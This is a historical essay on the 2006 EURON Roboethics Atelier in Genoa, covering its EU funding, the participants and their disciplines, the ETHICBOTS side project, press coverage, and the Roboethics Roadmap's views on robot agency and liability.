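# The 2006 EURON Roboethics Atelier in Genoa: program, participants and disciplines

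## EURON and why it funded a project on robot ethics

In 2005, the European Robotics Research Network (EURON) funded the EURON Roboethics Atelier, a project on the ethics of robotics. The project centred on a five-day meeting in Genoa, Italy, from 27 February to 3 March 2006, where roboticists met scholars from the humanities, law and the social sciences. It produced the Roboethics Roadmap, which sets out ethical problems and recommendations for each field of robotics. Most accounts of the project come from the people who ran it, above all the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio.

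### The network and its money

According to the first EURON network's entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds, Japan and the United States had tightly knit robotics communities because specific funding agencies had brought them together. Europe had the skills too, but they were scattered across countries with little coordination. EURON was a response to this problem, and the Commission funded the first network under its Fifth Framework Programme, one of the EU's multi-year research funding programmes.

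A second EURON followed under the Sixth Framework Programme and paid for the Atelier. Its contract ran from May 2004 to the end of April 2008, according to the University of Zagreb's project page, *European Robotics Research Network*. CORDIS's *IST-FET launches a 'Network of excellence' on 'European Robotics Network'* (2004) gives the Commission's contribution as €3.34 million over 48 months. The Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm coordinated the work, and the project's CORDIS entry lists 25 other participants. The money came through the Commission's unit for Future and Emerging Technologies, which was starting its "Beyond Robotics" initiative with three large research projects. Part of EURON's job was to link those projects with one another and with the rest of European robotics.

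The fullest description of the second network comes from a member of its managing board, Ognyan Manolov, in *EURON*, an undated paper. Much of it is in the future tense, so it is better evidence of what EURON planned than of what it did. Manolov lists five lines of work:

- research coordination, which included writing a roadmap for robotics research
- a joint programme of research
- education and training
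- links with industry
- dissemination, both to scientists and to the general public

EURON funded new ideas through the joint programme, which supported three kinds of work. A "prospective research project" tested an idea for up to a year, with about €100,000. A "topical study" was smaller, at €30,000 to €70,000. A "research atelier" (French for "workshop") brought people from several institutions and companies to one venue for a few days to a month to work on a well-defined topic. It was meant to get institutions or disciplines to work together, and could produce "a roadmap or a focussed study". EURON expected to sponsor at most one or two ateliers a year, at €100,000 each.

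A proposal for a grant of this size had to include a work plan, measurable deliverables, a timetable and a detailed budget. EURON's Network Board chose which proposals to fund, with an EU officer observing. Successful applicants received 40% of the money on signing and the other 60% only after the board approved their deliverables. If EURON kept to those terms with the Roboethics Atelier, the organisers had to deliver acceptable results before receiving most of their funding.

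It is unclear how much the organisers received. Their accounts give the year and purpose of the funding but not the amount, and neither the call they answered nor EURON's assessment of their proposal seems to be public. The best available guess is the planned €100,000. A roadmap was a normal thing for EURON to request. ISR/IST's *Euron Research Atelier on Network Robot Systems*, a project page from a Lisbon research institute, describes another atelier, which ran from December 2005 to December 2006 and also had to produce a roadmap for EURON.

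### The people who proposed it

The School of Robotics (Scuola di Robotica), a non-profit association in Genoa, coordinated the Atelier under Veruggio. Fiorella Operto, the School's other main figure in the project, helped organise the first symposium on roboethics and wrote about the project with Veruggio. *Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2006) lists Operto's affiliation as the School and Veruggio's as Italy's National Research Council.

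*The Birth of Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2005) names two partners in the School's proposal: LAAS, a robotics and automation laboratory of the French research organisation CNRS, and the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa. Both had close ties to EURON. In Manolov's plan, the Network Board had to consult a Strategic Advisory Committee before approving joint research, and the committee's permanent members included Raja Chatila of LAAS and Paolo Dario of Sant'Anna. Dario had also been involved in discussions of ethics and robotics since 2001. These ties do not show that either man influenced the decision, and EURON's rules required board members with a conflict of interest to leave the room.

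### From Tokyo to Barcelona

Veruggio dates the beginnings to a 2001 workshop in Tokyo, "Humanoids: a Techno-Ontological Approach", held alongside a conference on humanoid robots at Waseda University. Dario argued there that the engineer's job had changed. Industrial robots had served trained technical users, but the new machines would have to cooperate with people in general. Dario thought Europe's humanist culture was a good base for dealing with this change.

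José María Galván, a professor of theology at the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome, gave the subject its first name, "technoethics", meaning the ethical dimension of technology. Sources differ on when he introduced the term. In one account, Veruggio says Galván spoke about it in Tokyo in 2001. *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) lists a contribution by Galván entitled "Techno-Ethics" at the opening workshop of the 2002 International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), the field's large annual conference. He may well have spoken at both. His article on technoethics appeared in December 2003 in the magazine of the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. Galván argued in it, among other things, that human beings can use symbols because they have free will, and that a machine cannot imitate an activity that has no measure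 in time and space.

Veruggio coined the word "roboethics" in 2002, according to his December 2006 conference paper, *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*. The word made its official debut at the First International Symposium on Roboethics, held in Sanremo at the end of January 2004. The School of Robotics organised the two-day meeting with Dario's laboratory and a theological institute in Rome, and held it in the villa where Alfred Nobel spent his last years. *Roboethics*, a chronology from IRI, a robotics institute in Barcelona, lists sessions on the need for a roboethics, artificial intelligence, human-robot coexistence and "Robots for the Planet". The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui drew from the symposium a classification of roboticists' attitudes to ethics, which the Atelier later reused.

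Veruggio used "roboethics" to mean the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, not moral rules inside the machine. In a later interview (Veruggio and Operto, *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*), he ruled out any "ethical chip" in the hardware and called roboethics a human ethics.

On 25 February 2004, participants in a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, issued a World Robot Declaration. They expected the next generation of robots to coexist with human beings as partners, assist them physically and psychologically, and help bring about a safe and peaceful society. They also called for standards and for public bodies to adopt robots, so that the public would accept them. Veruggio counts the declaration among the steps towards roboethics, but it mostly expresses confidence in the technology, and its three expectations place no duty on designers or manufacturers.

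In the other event, which mattered more for the Atelier, the IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society set up a Technical Committee on Roboethics, whose members were Dario, Ronald Arkin and Kazuo Tanie. Its declared concerns, which IRI quotes, were unintended uses of robotics research in war, "the preservation of human integrity" in contact with robotic and bionic systems, and the idea of robot ethics itself. This gave roboethics a place in the profession's main society. Dario also had a part in the proposal to EURON.

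The committee organised a workshop at ICRA in Barcelona on 18 April 2005. Veruggio opened with a talk on the birth of roboethics, and Roberto Cordeschi and Guglielmo Tamburrini spoke on its relation to scientific method. Three case studies followed: Arkin on warfare, Dario on research that joins robotic devices to the human body, and Takanori Shibata on artificial emotional creatures. Atsuo Takanishi compared how people in Japan and Europe perceive robots, and Galván returned to technoethics.

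Veruggio announced in the written version of his Barcelona talk that EURON had funded the Atelier, so the decision must date from the first months of 2005. EURON planned to issue calls each March and October and to advertise each for at least three months before it closed. If it kept to that schedule, a March 2005 call would have closed too late, so the missing call is more likely to be the one from October 2004.

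The plan at that point was to meet in Rome in October 2005. *La nascita della Roboetica*, Veruggio's Italian version of the same paper, still gives Rome as the location but changes the year to 2006, and neither version mentions Genoa.

### The reasons for the grant

The best-attested reason for the funding is the one Veruggio gave in July 2006, that EURON funded the Atelier "with the aim of drawing the first Roboethics Roadmap". He placed that document within a larger planning exercise, EURON's Research Roadmap, a 20-year plan that reviewed the state of robotics and identified the main obstacles to progress. The Roboethics Roadmap was meant to do something similar for ethics, and it borrowed the Research Roadmap's classification of fields with few changes. Veruggio had already described the same aim in Barcelona, before the meeting took place. In 2005 he also hoped for a common language for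 scholars and others with a stake in robotics, a survey of the main ethical outlooks in different cultures and religions, and a "Rosetta Stone" of ethical guidelines adjusted to each outlook.

EURON's description of its ateliers fits this account, since a roadmap was one of the two results it expected from them. But the description doesn't explain why a network of engineers wanted a roadmap of ethics.

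The organisers based their case on the history of other sciences. In the 2005 version of their argument, researchers in nuclear physics and genetic engineering had faced the ethical consequences of their work only under the pressure of "dramatic and troubling events". The public in many countries, shocked by some of the effects, had then demanded a halt or strict control. By 2006 Veruggio's examples were nuclear physics, bioengineering and computer science. He argued that robotics was growing fast and would soon come under the same scrutiny from governments and ethics committees, so roboticists should start the discussion themselves before anything went wrong.

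The argument is partly moral, since people who build powerful machines should think about the harm they might do. It is also self-protective, since outsiders may decide what a field can research if it waits for a scandal. Veruggio was open about this second motive. In the interview with Operto, he worried that legends about rebellious or conscious robots could breed suspicion and lead people to obstruct advanced research. The argument is weak as history, because the roadmap cites Hiroshima and Nagasaki and biotechnology in human reproduction but does not show that an earlier debate would have changed what happened in either case.

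The argument shows why Veruggio and his colleagues wanted the project, but not necessarily why EURON funded it. They probably included some form of it in their proposal, since they repeated it so often, but no EURON document adopts it. The closest statement in EURON's own words is a passage in Manolov on the Research Roadmap. According to the passage, once robots moved beyond the factory into prosthetics and services, "human-robot co-existence and cooperation" would raise issues that needed policies, and EURON wanted a central role in developing them. That is a reason to fund work like the Atelier, though the passage mentions neither ethics nor past scandals.

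The rules of the Sixth Framework Programme may be a third reason. As Veruggio quoted them in Barcelona, they required all research to comply with fundamental ethical principles and every proposal to describe the ethical issues it raised. They also encouraged large projects and "Networks of Excellence", of which EURON was one, to bring in groups "to study the ethical impact of the research undertaken". The Atelier looks very much like the kind of work the Commission wanted to encourage.

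EURON may have acted on this encouragement, but that is still an inference. Veruggio set out the rules shortly before announcing the grant, but did not say that one led to the other. EURON's own statement, if anything, suggests otherwise. Manolov wrote that the network "does not have ethical issues" as the Commission's work programme and negotiation guide defined them, although some of the large projects around it did. He suggested that the EU might set up an ethical oversight committee for the whole of Beyond Robotics, and that EURON would then cooperate with it. So EURON probably did not think its contract required the Atelier. It could still have welcomed a proposal for work the Commission wanted, particularly as the Commission was ready to pay for such work elsewhere. In November 2005 ETHICBOTS, another project on the ethics of robots and bionic systems, held its first meeting in Naples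 with money from the Sixth Framework Programme's Science and Society budget.

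## How the Genoa meeting was prepared and run

The organisers had about a year to prepare the Genoa meeting. EURON decided in February 2005 to fund the project, according to Operto's *Elementi di roboetica* (2018). The original plan was to meet that October, only eight months later.

Veruggio described the preparations in the Roboethics Roadmap of July 2006 and twice more that December, once with Operto. The three descriptions are brief and nearly identical, so they amount to one account. The organisers agreed on the project's profile and then chose the participants. They then exchanged e-mails to settle the programme and asked each participant for several contributions.

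### Choosing the participants

The organisers discussed the profile of the roadmap project and fixed its "frame" before they selected any participants. Veruggio doesn't say who took part in this discussion or exactly what they decided. EURON had paid for a roadmap, so the people who came to Genoa could influence its contents but probably not the decision to write one.

The organisers then chose participants by three criteria:

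- earlier participation in activities on techno-ethics or roboethics
- a "cross-cultural attitude"
- an interest in applied ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with practical problems in fields such as medicine and engineering

It is unclear whether participants had to meet all three criteria, how many people the organisers approached, or whether anyone refused. The criteria do not include a person's standing in robotics, and they do not reserve places for manufacturers or for people who would live and work with robots.

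Very few people could have met the first criterion. "Roboethics" had been in public use for only two years, and Veruggio lists only about half a dozen earlier events, starting with the Tokyo workshop of 2001. The School of Robotics had organised one of them and the Technical Committee on Roboethics another. People from this circle already knew the basic questions and one another's views, which was useful for a meeting of only five days. Inviting them also meant that the Genoa meeting partly continued their earlier discussions.

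The second criterion is hard to interpret. "Cross-cultural" could refer to national and religious cultures, which clearly interested the organisers. Veruggio and Operto contrast European literature, where artificial beings often rebel, with Japanese mythology, where they say machines are always friendly to humanity. This contrast may be too simple. An article by Stefan Krebs in the same journal issue, summarised in Capurro's *The Quest for Roboethics* (2011), uses the Astro Boy comics to examine ethical conflicts between humans and robots in Japanese manga. The term could also refer to the cultures of science and the humanities, since Veruggio and Operto write of roboticists "in cross-cultural collaboration with scholars of Humanities". A "cross-cultural attitude" may therefore have meant little more than a willingness to talk to people from other disciplines.

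Together the criteria favoured people who already believed that the ethics of robotics mattered, and the first and third almost required that belief. One group in Cerqui's classification of roboticists regards its work as strictly technical and sees no social or moral responsibility in it. Such people had almost no way to be invited. The group may have been large. Operto wrote in 2018 that hardly any researcher would still defend this position in public, but that many professionals follow it in practice.

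How much the absence of sceptics matters depends on the meeting's purpose. The participants could list possible problems without sceptics, who might have spent the week arguing about whether to have the list at all. Sceptics would have been more useful for judging which problems were serious and which recommendations working engineers would ignore. Because the participants were selected for their interest in ethics, their agreement is also weak evidence of what roboticists in general thought.

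People who met all three criteria could still disagree on other questions. They could think of robots as mere machines, in which case roboethics is a kind of engineering ethics, or think that robots might one day be moral agents.

### The e-mails and the contributions

The programme came from e-mail discussions, presumably with the people selected. This gave the participants some say in what they would talk about. None of the correspondence seems to be public.

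The organisers asked each participant to prepare one major contribution in their own area of expertise and a few more on topics they wanted to discuss, even outside that area. They encouraged contributions that crossed disciplines and cultures.

The major contributions would give the other participants reliable material to work with. A lawyer in the audience cannot easily tell which of a robot's abilities are real and which are still hoped for, and a roboticist may not know how courts assign liability. The additional contributions made people speak as amateurs in front of specialists. A philosopher who spoke about surgical robots, for example, might have had to answer someone who built them. Such exchanges are uncomfortable, but they quickly reveal where two disciplines misunderstand each other.

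Veruggio and Operto had a particular reason to worry about misunderstandings, since they argue that words such as "autonomy", "learning", "consciousness" and "free will" do not have the same meaning for humans, animals and machines. An engineer usually calls a robot autonomous if it can operate for a while without human control, but a moral philosopher may use the word to mean the capacity to act on one's own reasons. The two could agree that autonomous robots raise problems of responsibility while having different problems in mind, and they might not notice if they only presented their own work to each other.

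The format risks weak contributions, because people who speak outside their field tend to repeat its best-known worries. It only works if specialists at the meeting correct them, which takes time. Even twenty participants with three contributions each would have produced sixty, or twelve for every day of the meeting. Either the contributions were short or many of them existed mainly on paper, but the organisers don't say which.

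### The five days

The meeting ran from a Monday to a Friday. Veruggio calls it "almost a week of discussions". On 12 April 2006, Emanuele Micheli of the School of Robotics wrote about it to an e-mail list for humanities scholars. In that message, *19.704 on roboethics*, Micheli (2006) called the Atelier "a workshop of a week" with scientists from robotics and the humanities, and referred readers to the website roboethics.org.

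The available sources record the meeting's dates and its two side events, but not the order of the sessions, who spoke on which day, who chaired, how long the discussions lasted or where the participants disagreed.

The chapters of the Roboethics Roadmap are not a reliable guide to the Genoa programme, because they follow EURON's existing classification and draw on much more than that week. The organisers also used papers and discussions from Sanremo, Fukuoka and Barcelona, from the 2005 Robocasa conference in Japan, and from a 2006 conference on biomedical robotics in Pisa. They collected documents from laboratories, examples of applications and statements from scientists, and consulted other experts over the internet. In his conference paper of December 2006, Veruggio says that the chapter on humanoid robots came from the participants' contributions and from "a broad array of documentation",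 without separating the two. The roadmap may therefore include topics that never came up in Genoa and give little space to others that were discussed there at length.

The same paper describes the Atelier as a survey of the fields of robotics over "the period of a year", which makes the five-day meeting part of a longer process. In Micheli's message, sent to the list less than six weeks after the meeting, the School offered to exchange ideas with any interested institution. It had chosen a small group of people it largely knew for the Atelier, and was now looking for new contacts among humanities scholars.

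### Two side events

The week included a presentation of ETHICBOTS, the other EU-funded project on robot ethics, which Veruggio called "parallel" to the Atelier. Its full title was "Emerging Technoethics of Human Interaction with Communication, Bionic and Robotic Systems", and it ran from 2005 to 2008. The University of Naples Federico II coordinated it under Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science who had spoken at the Barcelona workshop.

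According to the project's entry in CORDIS, ETHICBOTS aimed to identify and analyse the ethical issues that arise as human beings become integrated with artificial systems. It distinguished three forms of integration:

- with "softbots", meaning software agents that have no body
- with robots that share people's surroundings but do not enter their bodies
- with bionic devices physically joined to the body

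It planned to study issues including human identity and integrity, discrimination, the accountability of autonomous systems, and people's emotional bonds with machines. Like the Technical Committee, it was also concerned with unintended uses of research in war, especially with who is responsible for them.

The Atelier worked through robotics field by field, while ETHICBOTS started from the relationship between people and machines, and so included software that roboticists would not call robots. ETHICBOTS also had more ambitious plans for reaching outsiders. It wanted to teach researchers to talk to journalists and policymakers, build a knowledge base, and provide EU and national institutions with "techno-ethical monitoring, warning, and opinion generation". It also hoped to move the discussion from limiting research to encouraging and guiding it. Veruggio's group had a similar attitude, and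 the roadmap quotes Tamburrini's remark that precaution should not produce "paralysis of science and technology".

The presentation in Genoa probably described a plan and included few results. ETHICBOTS had held its first meeting only a few months earlier, and *Workshop of the ETHICBOTS project* (Gill and Tamburrini, 2007) dates the project's workshop on concepts and policies to 17 and 18 October 2006, more than seven months after Genoa.

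Many of them may have known the plan already. CORDIS lists nine partners besides Naples, including the School of Robotics, Sant'Anna and the CNRS (the parent body of LAAS), so everyone behind the proposal to EURON had a link to ETHICBOTS. The other six were the German research organisation Fraunhofer, a theological institute in Lugano, a media college in Stuttgart, and the universities of Reading, Middlesex and Pisa. Given this overlap, the presentation was mainly a way for related groups to avoid duplicating work.

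EURON funded the Atelier about nine months before ETHICBOTS first met, although the Vienna University of Technology's profile *Guglielmo Tamburrini* (TU Wien DIGHUM) calls ETHICBOTS "the first European project on the ethics of robotics". That description holds only if it excludes projects like the Atelier, which got its EU money through a network rather than its own contract.

Operto says that the editors of the roadmap and the ETHICBOTS partners both concluded that nobody, including designers and manufacturers, could predict exactly what a learning robot would do in a changeable human environment. A learning robot acts on patterns from its training and past experience. Its designers cannot anticipate every situation, so they can only estimate how it will behave in a new one, and more examples improve the estimate without making it certain. This makes it harder to hold designers responsible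 for harm, because people normally blame them for what they could have foreseen. Operto doesn't say when the two groups reached this view, and it may have been well after Genoa.

The other side event, held during the sessions, was a meeting of the chairs of the Technical Committee on Roboethics. Veruggio mentions it in half a sentence, without names or an agenda. According to the committee's own description, which Capurro quotes, its three original members were the founding co-chairs, and the later co-chairs were Veruggio, Arkin and Takanishi. The date of the change is uncertain, so it isn't clear whether Veruggio was a chair himself when he hosted the meeting. Arkin was in both groups, so he was probably a chair at the time. The committee mainly organised events and publications around the Robotics and Automation Society's conferences, so a week when many of the field's regular speakers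 were in Genoa was a convenient time to meet.

### Press coverage in June 2006

On 8 June, about three months after the meeting, *The Economist* published "Trust me, I'm a robot", a report mainly on ethical issues in robotics. *Ethical robots?* (2006), a post on a blog about the philosophy of information, recommended the report but found it disappointing. The report dealt mostly with safety, legal responsibility and sex, and the post criticised it for containing no ethics "in the sense in which a philosopher would use this word". For example, the report discussed whether to allow sex robots that look like children but, according to the post, missed the underlying question of whether pornography is still immoral when it involves no real person except the user.

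The post did suggest showing the report to sceptical colleagues who ask what computer ethics is for. The organisers in Genoa had similarly sceptical colleagues in robotics, whom their selection criteria had excluded from the meeting.

Later that month, Habershon and Woods (2006) reported directly on Veruggio's project in *The Sunday Times*. Their article, *No sex please, robot, just clean the floor*, said that an international team was about to publish a "code of ethics" for machines, and called Veruggio its chief architect. They expected the code in July, the date on the roadmap. The Kurzweil Library's summary of the story, published under the same title (2006), lists the main areas the team had identified: keeping robots under human control, preventing their illegal use, protecting the data they collect, and making each machine identifiable and traceable. It also quotes Henrik Christensen,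 a member of EURON's ethics group: "security, safety and sex are the big concerns".

The newspaper's description was wrong in two ways. The organisers had no "code" to publish, since their group, as they wrote in the roadmap, was not entitled to issue a declaration of principles. Their subject was also not the ethics of machines. All four areas in the summary involve duties for people, such as the engineer who must make the robot traceable or the company that holds its data. The four areas fairly represent roboethics in Veruggio's sense, although he rejected the idea in the headline.

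Some later accounts are even less reliable. An item in Bioethics Today about South Korea's plans for a robot ethics code dates the Genoa meeting of "a committee of EURON" to June 2006. The mistake may have come from the newspaper stories, which appeared that month.

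## The participants and their disciplines

The chairs of the Technical Committee on Roboethics are the only group that the organisers explicitly say attended the Genoa meeting. All five people who may have been chairs that week were roboticists, so the participants whose attendance is best documented came from robotics. Veruggio almost certainly attended in any case, since he coordinated the project and his association ran the meeting.

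### Evidence for individual names

After Veruggio, the most likely participant is Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who was probably one of the chairs. He may have described the meeting in an interview with Ubois, apparently from 2007. Arkin recalled that the biographers of the mathematician Norbert Wiener had spoken about Wiener's work at the second-to-last robot ethics workshop he had attended. He doesn't name the place. If the last workshop was the one in Rome in April 2007, Genoa is a good candidate, but so is the 2006 symposium in Pisa. Arkin's *On the Ethical Quandaries of a Practicing Roboticist* cites only Sanremo and Rome as earlier roboethics conferences, but it gives them as examples, so the omission of Genoa is little evidence that he wasn't there.

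The evidence that anyone else attended is weaker. Habershon and Woods's newspaper story mentions the Genoa meeting and quotes Arkin and Henrik Christensen, but doesn't say that either was there. Veruggio doesn't say who presented the ETHICBOTS project at the meeting, though its coordinator, the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, would have been the obvious speaker. The theologian José María Galván and the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui contributed ideas to the roadmap, but those ideas came from earlier events and publications, so they don't show that either attended. *Ethics and Robotics* lists Cerqui as a guest editor of the journal issue in which Veruggio and Operto published their article that December, which shows only that Cerqui was still in contact with the group.

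Lawyers and social scientists are the hardest participants to identify. In Barcelona in 2005, while the meeting was still being planned, Veruggio promised contributions from "philosophers, jurists, sociologists" as well as roboticists. Micheli, writing after the meeting, mentioned neither lawyers nor social scientists. No attendance list seems to be public, and none of the organisers' accounts names a lawyer or a sociologist who came, so their number is unknown and could have been very small.

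### Contributors and fields

In the roadmap, Veruggio credits "more than 50 scientists and technologists" from the sciences and humanities. This figure counts contributors to the document, which also drew on earlier events and internet consultations, so far fewer people may have attended the meeting in Genoa. He doesn't name the contributors or divide them by discipline. He repeated the figure in his conference paper of December 2006, but he and Operto wrote only of "many" contributors that same month.

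The organisers were more specific about the disciplines that roboethics would need in future. They listed thirteen:

- robotics, computer science, artificial intelligence and industrial design
- philosophy, ethics and theology
- biology/physiology, cognitive sciences, neurosciences and psychology
- law and sociology

The December versions list fourteen fields because they count biology and physiology separately. Experts from these fields were to work together in transnational projects and committees and adjust laws and regulations to the problems robots caused. Veruggio also expected new university courses and specialities to appear, as had happened with forensic medicine.

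Forensic medicine exists because courts need doctors who can answer legal questions, such as how and when someone died. The comparison suggests a similar expert for robots, perhaps one who could read a machine's records after an accident and explain to a judge what it had done. Such a person needs training in two fields, and a committee with one member from each of thirteen disciplines would not provide that training. This may be why Veruggio wanted new courses as well as committees.

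Economics is missing from the list, which is odd. In Barcelona, Veruggio had put the economy first among the areas for debate because machines had already replaced people in various jobs. The roadmap also lists job losses as a problem with both humanoid and industrial robots. Arkin wrote that possible work on robots for places such as shipyards had caused him more soul-searching than his research on weapons or companion robots. A roboticist may foresee large job losses but cannot directly influence what support the workers will get.

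### Four views of what a robot is

The clearest disagreement in the roadmap is over what a robot is. Veruggio describes four views and attributes the differences to roboticists, researchers and the general public, but he doesn't report any debate about them in Genoa. The views have quite different implications for responsibility, which he doesn't work out.

Many people think that a robot, however sophisticated, is just a machine, with no consciousness or free will and no more autonomy than its designer gave it. On this view, only the people who design, make or use a robot can be responsible for what it does. This works better for unpredictable robots than one might expect. Drug companies already answer for products whose effects they cannot predict exactly, and they are legally expected to test those products and warn people about the risks.

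Galván thought that robots have an ethical dimension. In his view, technology, like language, is one of the ways human beings differ from animals, rather than an addition to them. A humanoid robot is a symbolic device that people design to extend their own powers and to act with charity. People therefore remain responsible, and their responsibility extends to the machine's purpose. A manufacturer could do wrong even by building a perfectly safe robot, if it served a bad end. Blaming the robot makes little sense, since Galván had already denied that machines could imitate human free will.

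The philosopher Luciano Floridi counted artificial agents as moral agents because they can perform actions "for good or evil". They can also be moral patients, meaning that others can act on them for good or evil. Neither role requires mental states, and a moral agent in this sense need not have free will or responsibility either. Philosophers can therefore assess what a machine does without first deciding whether it thinks or feels. The roadmap calls this "mind-less morality".

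Floridi's definition separates doing evil from being responsible for it, so calling a robot a moral agent might justify repairing it or switching it off, but does not establish who is to blame for an injury. People may still be responsible, but the definition does not specify which people, and a manufacturer could find it convenient to describe the robot as the agent.

J. Storrs Hall of the Foresight Institute, an American organisation concerned with future technologies, imagined machines that are morally better than people. Veruggio quoted his argument at length in Barcelona. Hall argued that people have a duty to preserve what they value, such as knowledge, the arts and the biosphere, and that morally superior machines would value these things more and take better care of them. People must therefore build such machines if they can, and it would be arrogant to assume that humans are "the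 final word in goodness". On this view, the makers would be at fault for *not* building the machines, and the machines, which would have consciences, could presumably answer for their own actions. However, people would have to recognise a superior morality using their own inferior one, and a machine with worse values might convince them just as easily.

Hall's argument is conditional, and the passage in the Barcelona paper begins "Suppose we can build" such machines. The roadmap omits this condition and presents Hall's view as a forecast that robots will have consciences and exceed us.

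Some of the views are compatible. A roboticist could regard every robot of 2006 as a mere machine and still agree with Hall about the distant future. Galván and Hall are harder to reconcile, because it is hard to see how a machine that can never have free will could be morally superior to humans. These are the views of individuals and do not necessarily represent their disciplines.

Roboticists disagreed among themselves. Arkin was working for the US Army on an "artificial conscience" to make armed robots obey the laws of war, a kind of artificial ethics that Veruggio's group left out of the roadmap. He believed that such robots could eventually behave more ethically in battle than soldiers, who sometimes commit or tolerate illegal acts. This resembles Hall's view, but by more ethical behavior Arkin meant better compliance with rules that humans had written. He told Ubois that some colleagues,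 especially Europeans, felt strongly about the ethics of military robots, though the discussions were never angry. One American colleague, Ben Kuipers, was a Quaker and had refused military funding throughout his career.

### Roboticists' attitudes to ethics

Cerqui classified roboticists by how much they cared about ethics, regardless of how they defined a robot. Some had no interest in ethics because they considered their work strictly technical. Others had short-term concerns and judged robots as good or bad by the values and conventions of their society. For example, they wanted robots to respect people or help the elderly. Those with long-term concerns thought about global problems such as the digital divide, and wondered whether industrialised countries should develop robotics differently to make it more useful to poor countries.

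Veruggio gives no numbers for the groups. His Barcelona paper contains two comments that are missing from the roadmap. In the first, he says that the values behind the short-term concerns are relative, since they are those of today's industrialised countries. In the second, he says that even the roboticists with long-term concerns do not explicitly ask what robots are for. Both comments criticise people who care about ethics, so the roadmap, which omits them, reflects badly only on the uninterested roboticists.

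Arkin's experience does not fit the scheme very well. He told Ubois that colleagues usually responded well when he raised ethical questions, although part of this was "lip service". Most of them, he said, hadn't thought about the subject, which is different from thinking about one's responsibilities and denying them. Arkin himself is also hard to classify. He says he is concerned with the "here-and-now practice of robotics", but he worries about unemployment with worldwide effects.

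Most of these ideas are older than the Genoa meeting. The Barcelona paper of April 2005 already includes Cerqui's three attitudes, Hall's argument and Galván's technoethics. It does not include Floridi's view or the view of robots as mere machines, but Floridi's view also predates Genoa, since the roadmap's bibliography dates his article with J. W. Sanders on the morality of artificial agents to 2001. At most, the participants in Genoa helped to arrange existing views into a set of four.

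### Liability for robots that learn

The Barcelona paper also raised responsibility as a legal question, in a single line about who answers for what robots do or fail to do. The roadmap is more specific. Veruggio lists "assignment of liability for misbehaviours or crimes" as a problem for household, networked and military robots. He also lists unpredictable behaviour for all three, and gives machine learning as the cause for household and military robots.

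According to the roadmap, designers build their own conception of intelligence into a robot's control algorithm and give the robot models of the world. The robot then learns from experience, partly by trial and error, and evaluates its own actions, so its designers cannot fully predict what it will do.

Suppose a household robot learns from its owner's habits to leave the back door open, and a small child wanders out and gets hurt. The designer chose the learning method, the manufacturer sold the robot, and the owner supplied the habits. Under a negligence rule, a court asks who failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, and it may find that nobody did. Under strict liability, the manufacturer might have to compensate the child's family without being at fault, but manufacturers might then become reluctant to sell robots that learn. Veruggio doesn't choose between such rules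 in the chapters that raise the problem.

The phrase "misbehaviours or crimes" also combines civil and criminal liability, which the law usually separates. A court can often award compensation for harm that nobody intended, but most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, which the robots of 2006 could not have. A prosecutor would have to look for a person, such as someone who had taken control of the robot to commit fraud. A lawyer would probably have separated the two, so the wording is a faint sign that lawyers had little part in the drafting.

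In the interview with Habershon and Woods, Arkin asked how much authority people would delegate to machines, and whether this would include lethal force or crowd control. Whoever delegates that authority to a military robot is an obvious candidate for responsibility, even if they cannot predict everything it will do.

It may also be hard to prove what happened. For humanoid robots, the roadmap recommends a recorder like an aircraft's black box, identification numbers, and a way for operators to limit a robot's autonomy when they cannot be sure it will behave correctly. A recorder and a number would help a court establish which robot caused the harm and how, but not who should pay. The recommendations for household, networked and military robots do not include a liability rule either. The roadmap places autonomous road vehicles under outdoor robotics, and its list of problems for that field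 includes neither liability nor accidents.

In *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe* (2008), a study for ETHICBOTS, Nagenborg, Capurro and colleagues found only a few ethical regulations that dealt explicitly with robots, but a vast number that might apply to them. Lawyers would have to work out how rules written for other products and activities applied to a machine that kept learning after it was sold.

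## The roadmap written after the meeting

Veruggio finished release 1.1 of the Roboethics Roadmap in July 2006, about four months after the Genoa meeting, and marked it for restricted circulation. Only about 13 of its 42 pages deal with particular kinds of robots. In the earlier chapters, Veruggio summarises theories of ethics, explains how an oath differs from a charter or a law, and lists international declarations and organisations concerned with ethics in science. Much of this is reference material, such as the descriptions of the kinds of ethical code, which come from a report Kathinka Evers wrote for the European Commission. The discussions in Genoa and at the earlier events probably contributed most to the chapters on robots.

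### From restricted draft to public release

Parts of the text seem to have been written before July. Release 1.1 is still called release 1.0 in places, and it describes the Atelier's year-long survey of robotics in the future tense.

Two papers followed in December 2006. Veruggio's conference paper, for researchers in humanoid robotics, reprinted most of the roadmap's chapter on humanoids. The roadmap says only that people may sometimes mistake a humanoid for a human being, but in the paper Veruggio expected people to live with such robots in the "not so distant future". His article with Operto, for scholars of information ethics, concentrated on the reasons for the project and its limits.

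Veruggio planned for a larger group to discuss the roadmap online. More than 50 specialists in robotics and ethics from Europe, the United States and Japan had shown interest in commenting, though they had not taken part in the Atelier. None of their comments seem to be public.

In April 2007, Veruggio and Operto presented the results in *The Roboethics Roadmap* (2007) at a roboethics workshop in Rome, during the ICRA conference. The workshop's website carried release 1.2 of the roadmap. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo later cited this release, and the parts he quotes or summarises match release 1.1, so the revision probably changed little in those parts. No later release is known.

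### The limits Veruggio set

Veruggio considered only problems reasonably foreseeable within about ten years, half the period that EURON's Research Roadmap covered. He thought it too early to discuss robots with consciousness, free will, emotions or a sense of dignity, so he did not examine whether robots might be owed the same respect and rights as human workers.

The limit was sensible in a document for working engineers, who could not have tested advice about conscious robots. But Veruggio does not always keep to it. He predicts in the introduction that humanity will coexist this century with "the first alien intelligence" it has met, and he begins the humanoid chapter with the ambition to surpass human intelligence. The ten years ended in 2016. In *Twenty Years of Roboethics*, a talk he gave two decades after proposing the word, Veruggio said that the scope of roboethics needed reconsidering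 because of personal service robots and the use of AI in robotics.

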